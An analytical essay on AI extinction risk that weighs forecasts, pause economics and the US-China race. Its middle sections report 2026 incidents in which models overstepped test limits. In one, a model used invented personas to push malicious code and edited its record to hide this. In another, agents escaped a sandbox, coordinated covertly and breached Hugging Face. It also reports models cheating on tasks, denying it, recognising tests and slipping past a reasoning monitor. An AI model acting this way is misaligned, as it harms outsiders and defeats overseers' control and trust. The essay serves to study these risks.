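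Starting points matter so much because evidence multiplies a person's odds. Suppose an event is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Someone who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which the event raises to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Someone who starts at 0.12% moves to about 0.36%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same event, yet the gap between their estimates has grown. Raising the sceptic's estimate to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one, and few events before a catastrophe provide evidence that strong.

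The best short-term test the two groups found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

Superforecasters have not been good at predicting AI progress. In an earlier tournament, in 2022, they assigned an average probability of 9.7% to advances on AI benchmarks that later occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts underestimated progress too. These errors are a reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress. They are less relevant to forecasts of extinction risk, because a person can misjudge how soon AI will master mathematics and still be right that it won't cause extinction.

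### The UK test incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models' hacking ability by asking them to break into simulated networks. In July 2026 it ran one such exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, a model went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

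In the most serious case, the model tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It made up several people and used them to pressure the project's real maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had made the behaviour easier by deliberately leaving the internet connection on and the developers' safety filters off, and by not telling the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. But in others the model had everything it needed and still went outside the exercise.

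Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed versions of the scenario in simulation for AISI to test whether the model thought the people it targeted were part of the game. The model often wrote in its reasoning that its targets were simulated, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) thinks such failures matter beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervising them.

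Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's newer models behaved better in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training, or from the newer models noticing more often that they are being tested, in which case good test results are weak evidence of how they behave outside tests.

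Anthropic had a similar problem in its own tests. In four incidents, its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. In July the company said the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or had tried to evade oversight.

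### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and the models had got round the controls.

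*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes an attack that roughly 700 AI agents carried out over several days. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI let two people from METR and a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research investigate for six days. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) adds that by cooperating, the agents could pursue goals that none of them could have achieved alone.

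Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought the hack was "exactly what has been predicted" on several levels. He has a point. Omohundro and Bostrom expected capable systems to treat barriers as obstacles and to seek resources they could use, and hundreds of agents did roughly that. However, OpenAI had assigned the agents to hack, though it had not authorised the target, the escape or the teamwork.

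Less serious misbehaviour seems to be common. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. In an earlier test, however, AISI used four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no case of sabotage.

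### From misbehaviour to extinction

To take over, an AI system would need aims that outlast a single task, the ability to hide them for a long time, and enough power to overcome people's attempts to stop it. The July incidents show that capable models will sometimes break rules their operators took for granted, deceive strangers and work together to finish a job. This undermines Andreessen's confidence that nothing can go badly wrong with software that has no desires of its own. But the incidents are not evidence of a secret long-term goal, because a system hiding one would have had no reason to expose itself by pestering a stranger over a piece of code.

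The incidents also show limits to what the models can do. Hugging Face's own detection system noticed the intrusion, and an ordinary software maintainer defeated the most elaborate deception in the UK test. But AISI warned that several cases were close calls and that the outcome depended on people being alert. More capable models may write more convincing messages.

An AI agent can be dangerous through carelessness even if it does not seek power. An agent that will attack a stranger's software to finish an exercise might one day damage a hospital network or a power grid for an equally trivial reason. Such an accident could kill many people without coming close to causing human extinction. Someone could therefore be alarmed by the July incidents and want strict controls on AI agents, while still putting the risk of extinction close to the sceptics' 0.12%.

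The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, took a similar position in February 2026. It concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. It also warned that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use. The July incidents, five months later, do not clearly contradict its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but was less comfortable about how quickly the models were changing.

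### How fast AI is improving

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

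METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving relies on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

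Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like rapid progress. But METR took no payment from Anthropic, reached its own conclusions, and could have reported finding nothing unusual.

A doubling may also understate the change inside the company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency with which researchers use it. If computing power is still growing at the same rate, efficiency must account for the whole speed-up. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, the total was two. For the total to reach four while computing power still contributes one, efficiency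 must contribute three, so it has to grow three times as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

Efficiency gains come from researchers' work and from the computing power they use for experiments. If both matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so tripling output takes nine times the work. Cotra allows for a smaller speed-up, which would lower the estimate, and for ideas becoming harder to find, which would raise it. She guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The company's staff informally report about 12 times. The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, and Cotra says much higher or lower answers are plausible.

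Cotra adds that if the acceleration keeps reinforcing itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that it is now clear AI will be able to do all AI research sooner than he had expected. He is less sure that runaway progress would follow, because researchers still need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could slow them later, though it hasn't yet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear speed-up on several measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same gains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the measurements are getting worse as models outgrow the tests.

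The pace of AI progress matters because much of the case for optimism depends on learning from mistakes. Barnett and colleagues think developers could have time to do that, and Andreessen's firm wants law to follow experience. Both positions depend on people learning from one system before the next arrives. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, about 13 months' worth of progress took place in those seven months. If finding and fixing a fault takes as long as before, each fix will apply to a more outdated system.

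Repair may also get faster, because AI can help with it. When Anthropic searched for more incidents, it scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, more than any team of people could have read. The company's newer models also improved. In a re-creation of one of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors did so about 30% of the time. Accelerationists expect this kind of correction. But one of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the worst of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

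### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case against expecting an AI catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it, partly because factory owners had to rebuild their factories before electric motors were much use. They expect AI to spread just as slowly wherever mistakes can do serious harm, because hospitals, banks and governments need time to learn what they can trust.

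Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that an AI system can do only what people allow it to do, so people can stay safe by limiting its permissions, monitoring and auditing it, and keeping the means to switch it off, as engineers already do with other unreliable machines. They therefore do not think that safety depends on giving AI the right goals. They expect that a system that took its instructions to absurd extremes would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They oppose restricting AI to a few approved developers because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

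The 2026 incidents partly support them. Ordinary precautions stopped the worst outcome in the UK test, and Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour behind the three of its own incidents that it has studied in depth. The assumption that careful people will use such precautions looks weaker. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic know as much about dangerous AI as anyone, yet all three had models loose on the internet in ways they had not intended or had not thought through, so less expert organisations may do worse.

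METR's finding is harder to reconcile with the normal-technology view. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because an error can kill a patient and the staff have other work to do. AI laboratories face few such obstacles. Their staff build the tools themselves, can usually tell from a test score whether a change has worked, and have strong reasons to use the tools immediately. AI research could therefore accelerate sharply while most of the economy changes at the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

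In November 2025 the two worked with the *AI 2027* team, which had written a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, to list their points of agreement. Both sides thought that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a system with the full range of human abilities, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret, self-accelerating burst of progress inside a company. They still disagreed mainly about how soon a system with the full range of human abilities would exist.

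### Sacks and the failed predictions

On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception, David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He described them as predictions that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the best models performed similarly, companies kept overtaking one another, and people still had to give the models their objectives and check their work, though he allowed that this could change.

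Much of Sacks's description holds up. No company has established a lasting lead, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still overtaking one another in late 2026. People still set the objectives, although in July 2026 the agents chose their own victims. But METR dates the faster pace at Anthropic from October 2025, about two months after Sacks wrote, and thinks that AI is now responsible for most of the acceleration. A doubled pace is much closer to self-improvement than anything he could see that August, though people can still measure it, so it is not the sudden leap he was mocking.

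Sacks also judged the forecasts too early. *AI 2027* predicted a rapid take-off in 2027, and the researchers in the 2023 survey thought it would take more than 20 years for machines to have an even chance of surpassing people at everything. Neither forecast could have failed by the summer of 2025. The same caution applies to the absence of a catastrophe since then. If the true risk were 1% a year, there would still be a 97% chance of getting through three years unharmed, so three quiet years barely help to show whether the risk is 1% or zero.

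### What would change minds

Sceptics would find it most telling if a system pursued an aim nobody had given it, kept that aim across tasks and hid it from the people in charge. Investigators have looked for this behaviour in Anthropic's incidents and have not found it. It would also count if an agent resisted correction in ordinary use with its safeguards on, because every serious incident so far has happened in a hacking test. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere.

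Existential-risk researchers would have reason to worry less if progress slowed even though AI was doing most of the research, because that would suggest that computing power or a shortage of ideas limits progress. They would also have reason to worry less if the rate of harmful actions in re-created incidents kept falling, from 80% to 30% and then to nearly zero. That would be convincing only if researchers knew that the models were not just recognising the test, which they currently do not know. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions in the re-created exercise only after their output had correctly identified the surroundings as simulated.

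## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of catastrophe

Two people can agree that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether to slow it down. If AI would also save lives, as Andreessen argues, then delaying it would let some people die. With a few assumptions, one calculation can include both the deaths from delay and the risk of catastrophe.

### The break-even for people now alive

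About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end these deaths immediately. Each year of delay then costs 0.75% of the population, while a catastrophe costs all of it. A delay of d years therefore helps people now alive only if:

reduction in the chance of catastrophe > 0.75 × d percentage points

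A ten-year pause is worth it only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least 7.5 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% would be enough, but cutting it from 10% to 5% would not.

The rule is approximate. It slightly overstates the harm of waiting when the risk is high, because people who die during a pause would have been saved only if AI had gone well. Even if cures took ten years to reach everyone, a one-year pause would delay the whole rollout by a year, and about as many people would miss the cures because of the pause as if the rollout were immediate.

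The number of deaths AI would prevent matters much more. A pause that stopped work on superintelligence but let medical AI continue would also cause fewer deaths through delay than a general pause.

Most people who would die during a delay are old, and whether their age matters depends on what AI could do. If AI could make old people young again, an 80-year-old who died waiting would lose about as much as a 20-year-old. But if AI only cured diseases, the people who died waiting might each lose 15 years of life, while a catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person. In that case, counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the requirement for justifying a delay to 15/40 of what it was.

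| What AI would do | Risk a one-year delay must remove | Risk a ten-year delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent every death | 0.75 points | 7.5 points |
| Prevent half of deaths | 0.38 points | 3.8 points |
| Give everyone who would have died 15 more years | 0.28 points | 2.8 points |
| Give half of them 15 more years | 0.14 points | 1.4 points |

A pause also can't remove more risk than there is. On the first line's assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 0.12%, like the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, should accept a delay of no more than two months, even if it made AI perfectly safe. For the concerned group, which put the risk at 20%, the limit is nearly 27 years.

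The hardest input to estimate is how much a year of delay would reduce AI risk, which nobody has measured. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes a reduction of about 1%, apparently meaning one percentage point, which would narrowly pass the test. It also argues that waiting adds little danger from other sources, since it puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century.

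Suppose each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 10%, the first year removes 1 percentage point, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and the fourth 0.73. People now alive would gain from a three-year pause but not from a fourth year. If the risk starts at 5%, the first year removes only half a point, so they would not gain from any pause. If nobody did useful safety work during a pause, the delay would cause just as many deaths without reducing the risk.

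### When future people count

In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated how much is lost through delay if people who do not yet exist matter as much as those who do. The universe contains enough energy to support enormous numbers of lives, and some of it is wasted every second before civilisation spreads into space. Despite this loss, Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, should prioritise safety over speed.

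The resources will last for billions of years, so a century's delay would waste only a tiny fraction of them, while extinction would waste them all. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years.

If only people now alive count, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of only about 16 months. Counting future generations as well makes the justified delay more than seven million times longer, and no other input changes the result nearly as much. This is awkward for e/acc, because Verdon and bayeslord want civilisation to spread to the stars, and anyone who values that future for its size has far more reason to avoid extinction than to hurry.

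Many people reject Bostrom's premise because they think killing someone is much worse than failing to create a happy person. They may also doubt that humanity will last a billion years. But a weaker premise would still support more caution. If all future people together mattered only as much as the people alive today, a catastrophe would be twice as bad and the break-even would fall to about 0.38 points a year.

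### How much risk extra income is worth

AI could also make people much richer. The economist Charles Jones modelled how much risk of extinction that would justify. In the simplest model from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Society chooses how long to run it, and should stop when:

v(c) = u(c) / [u′(c) × c] = g/δ

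The wellbeing, or "utility", that a person gets from a year with consumption c is u(c), and u′(c) is how much a little more consumption would add to it. v(c) combines the two and gives the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. The growth rate is g, and the yearly risk is δ.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, starts at about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, growth divided by risk is 10, so society should run the AI until v reaches 10. If the risk is 2% a year, growth divided by risk is 5. Since v is already higher than that, society should not start.

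How long v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling a person's income adds the same amount of wellbeing whether the person is poor or rich. Consumption then has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction.

If γ is 2, extra income loses value much faster. With today's average consumption set at 1, the formula for wellbeing becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so the average American is at 6 and even infinite wealth could not take anyone above 7. In this case, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and total risk has reached 4%.

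Jones also considers a single gamble at the start, in a world that would otherwise grow at 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking:

| γ | For 10% growth | For infinite consumption at once | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Simple arithmetic gives the 7.1% in the middle row. Infinite consumption would raise wellbeing from 6 to 7, so if incomes would otherwise stay flat, a person should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of catastrophe, or 14%, to get it. Ordinary growth would close half of that gap without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

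Longer lives change how much risk is worth taking because, as Jones notes, deaths from disease and deaths from extinction are "in the same units". Andreessen's promise of new medicines is therefore a much stronger argument for taking risks than his promise of AI tutors.

The model also helps explain why people disagree. With γ at 2, a person with average US consumption should accept a risk of at most 1.7% a year for 10% growth. Someone with half that consumption should accept up to 4%, because the extra income would do more for them.

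Jones calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up", and he treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer, which Houlden's 2024 extension of the model adds. In August 2025 Houlden found that an error in the code had hidden some of the best solutions, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

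One of Jones's results seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because the two consider different choices. Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it. If AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can then make a 90% risk acceptable, because every later generation would live longer too. Bostrom's 2003 argument assumes that the benefits will still be available after a delay, in which case future generations lose very little by waiting.

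### Bostrom's surgery

In 2026 Bostrom returned to the question, counting only the interests of people who already exist. Yudkowsky and Soares say everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", and he compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his first model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, their yearly death rate stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching now raises life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

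Even the 97% is no argument against a pause, because the alternative in this model is to go without superintelligence for ever. Bostrom therefore adds a second model in which safety research steadily lowers the risk. His formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the chance of catastrophe falls to:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety research shrinks the risk. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, P* is 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the optimal delay is only eight months.

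Much of that impatience comes from the value Bostrom chose for m₀. To make the average person live another 40 years, he sets the death rate at 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, from the start. About 22% of people would then die in the first decade. At today's rate of 0.75%, only about 7% would. Putting the lower rate into the same formula reduces P* to 6% and makes most of the waits much longer:

| Risk at the start | Best delay with a 2.5% death rate | Best delay with a 0.75% death rate |
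|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 25 years |

The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so realistic answers lie between the two columns. A pause of several years is still reasonable for someone who puts the initial risk at 20%, even if they care only about people now alive. Someone who puts it at 5% should not wait in either case, unless safety research moves faster.

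Bostrom's later models are more detailed but keep the 2.5% rate. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a working superintelligence to study, then slow down once they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, an initial 20% risk justifies a pause of 1.3 years at that stage. By then the risk would have fallen to about 10%, and under the model, launching would be better than waiting longer. In another version, developers test the system repeatedly and launch sooner if it passes, which usually works better than fixing a date in advance.

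He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should reach the capability quickly, then be ready to pause before full deployment. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new agency and ends when a rival catches up. He warns that a government pause could come too early, produce rules that only appear to improve safety, or become permanent. Computing power could also accumulate during the pause, making later progress more sudden.

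A developer might not launch AGI at the time that is best for everyone, though. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a catastrophe risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques may therefore lead such developers to launch earlier, which would offset some of the safety gain.

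Critics mostly attacked the decision to leave out future people. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a small chance of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now. Another pointed out that people want things a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy children and a world that outlasts them. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse a view that leaves out future people as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. He also noted that governments spend much more on the present population than on distant generations.

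That is a fair defence of the exercise, but readers can easily miss the qualifications. The second commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration. Within days, Clark (2026) summarised it in *Import AI 445* under the heading that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so on Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from speed than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

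### Whether speed can lower the risk

Another argument for speed is that it can reduce the risk to humanity's survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin by assuming that the danger in any year depends on which technologies exist. A world that can engineer viruses but can't make vaccines quickly is in danger until it learns to. If that period lasts 50 years with a 0.2% risk each year, the total risk is about 10%. If all research goes twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 5%. If research stops during that period, the danger never ends and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

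In symbols, the total risk is:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk of catastrophe at that level, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X), where X is the yearly risk added up over the time spent at every level. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, which makes X smaller and survival more likely.

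Growth can also reduce risk by making people richer, because they will give up more money for safety once an extra dollar adds little to their wellbeing. Risk may therefore rise while a society is developing and fall when it is rich, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve and have also looked for in pollution. The rapid fall in the value of an extra dollar, which makes Jones's society cautious about AI, is here a reason for optimism about growth.

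The argument depends on where the danger comes from. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of living with a technology from the risk of developing it. If each invention carries a fixed risk, developing inventions faster brings the risk sooner without raising the total, but speed can raise the total if hurried experiments are more dangerous than careful ones. Their examples of development risk include building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact", which is close to what existential-risk researchers fear most.

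The case for faster progress also depends on governments responding well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy improves at a fixed pace, however fast technology advances. Slow technological progress then leaves some chance of surviving forever, but progress above a certain speed makes a catastrophe inevitable. Legislatures that take years to pass a law look more like the government in this example than the ideal planner in the main model.

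According to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model because it treated consumption as the source of danger. The most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself, so a society that chose to consume less would not necessarily be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model avoids this problem because it lets technology drive the risk. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the early model, raised the harder problem that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may keep doing so however rich they become.

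Supporters of growth have taken up the model. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration*, for example, presents faster AI as the solution to AI risk. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". But according to the 2025 slides, the result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI. The result is an argument against stopping all technology, which few existential-risk researchers want.

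### When progress has lasting value

The philosopher Toby Ord asks in *On the value of advancing progress* (2024) whether speeding up progress would still matter in the very long run. He had already set out a way to measure this in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, where he draws a curve showing how well humanity is doing at each moment and treats the area under it as the value of the whole future. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve one year to the left.

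The value of faster progress depends on what ends civilisation. Suppose a year at today's level of development is worth 1, and a year at the final level is worth 100. If something outside human control ends civilisation on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 100, for a gain of 99. But the end might instead come from an invention, such as a weapon more destructive than nuclear bombs and easier to make, an example in Forethought's version of the paper. Faster progress would then also bring the end forward by a year, so humanity would go through the same stages but lose a year worth 1.

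Even in the good case, the gain is one better year, however long the future lasts. The value of avoiding extinction grows with the length of the future, so if humanity could survive for millions of years, avoiding extinction is worth much more than that one year. Ord thinks we know too little about how progress and extinction are connected to assume that faster progress is better. He suggests either finding out more or speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others.

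Ord's argument undermines the broader claim, common in e/acc, that moving faster is good for civilisation's long-term future. It does not invalidate the break-even calculation, because an earlier cure would still benefit the 62 million people who die each year.

### Choosing what to speed up

Bostrom proposed such a policy in 2002 and called it differential technological development. Governments and funders would hold back dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them.

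Suppose a tool for engineering pandemics is four years away and a reliable defence is nine years away, which leaves a dangerous period of five years. If all research goes twice as fast, the tool arrives in two years and the defence in four and a half, so the dangerous period shrinks to two and a half years but starts two years sooner. If only research on the defence goes twice as fast, the period shrinks to six months and still starts in four years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower the risk more than changing the speed of all research.

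*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes delay as directing effort towards goals other than acceleration, which does not have to mean less science. It argues that a few years of delay could be quite valuable if transformative AI may arrive soon.

Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is the best-known version. His November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* argued that the pursuit of profit would not automatically produce the technologies people most need, and called for more work on things like vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy, because Buterin prefers defences that people can use without handing control to a government or a large company. He shares e/acc's fear of concentrated power but not its confidence that faster progress is generally better.

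An accelerationist can object that nobody knows in advance which technologies are defensive. A program that finds software flaws helps both the engineer who repairs them and the criminal who exploits them, and vaccine researchers need to study dangerous viruses. Someone also has to choose which projects to support, and Verdon doubts that any central authority understands civilisation well enough to steer it. These are serious objections to restricting research, because an official might ban the work that would have led to a cure, but they are weaker against paying for obvious protections. Clean air in a public building protects people who don't pay for it, so markets will provide too little of it even if they work well otherwise.

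The safety side mainly doubts whether defences would work against a superintelligence. Better vaccines and safer software make it harder for people to misuse AI, and they would limit some of the damage that a system like those in the July 2026 incidents could do. But if MIRI is right, a superintelligence could find weaknesses that the people building the defences had never considered. Defences also take time to build. AI research can speed up within months, but replacing the ventilation in a country's schools and hospitals takes years.

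Buterin accepted part of this criticism. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause. As a stronger measure to keep in reserve, he suggested that governments develop a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give humanity time to prepare. If AI would otherwise have prevented all deaths during a two-year pause, the pause would have to reduce risk by 1.5 percentage points to be worth it for people now alive.

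## Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

Buterin's emergency measure would cut computing power everywhere at once, but if the United States slowed down alone, China could keep going. This was the most influential argument against regulating AI in Washington, and President Trump used it in May and September 2026. Semafor summarises the accelerationist version as a fear that regulation could hamstring the United States in its race with China.

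The argument against slowing down is that advanced AI could bring a decisive military and economic advantage, and that whoever has it could set the terms on which everyone else lives. Anthropic, which favours regulation, also warns of a world in which authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and the best models allow "automated repression at scale". An American slowdown might also give up the country's lead without making anyone safer. If Chinese laboratories carried on, the world would still face the danger of a misaligned superintelligence, only somewhat later and from developers whom American regulators cannot inspect.

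The risk of losing the lead to China is a good reason to reject a particular safety rule only if China is close behind and the rule would shrink the US lead by a meaningful amount. China must also be likely to keep racing if the United States slows down, and being first must make the leader safer.

### How close China is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

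CAISI (2026) reached a similar figure when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined, in April 2026. It treated models like students sitting an exam, and used their right and wrong answers to estimate both the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question. DeepSeek V4 came out about eight months behind the frontier. The gap depended heavily on the test:

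| Test | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The puzzles and the PortBench tasks are not public, so developers can't easily prepare for them. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

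DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026)). The mathematics scores suggest that a difference of a few percent can still represent months of progress, because a test that both models have nearly mastered cannot measure how far apart they are.

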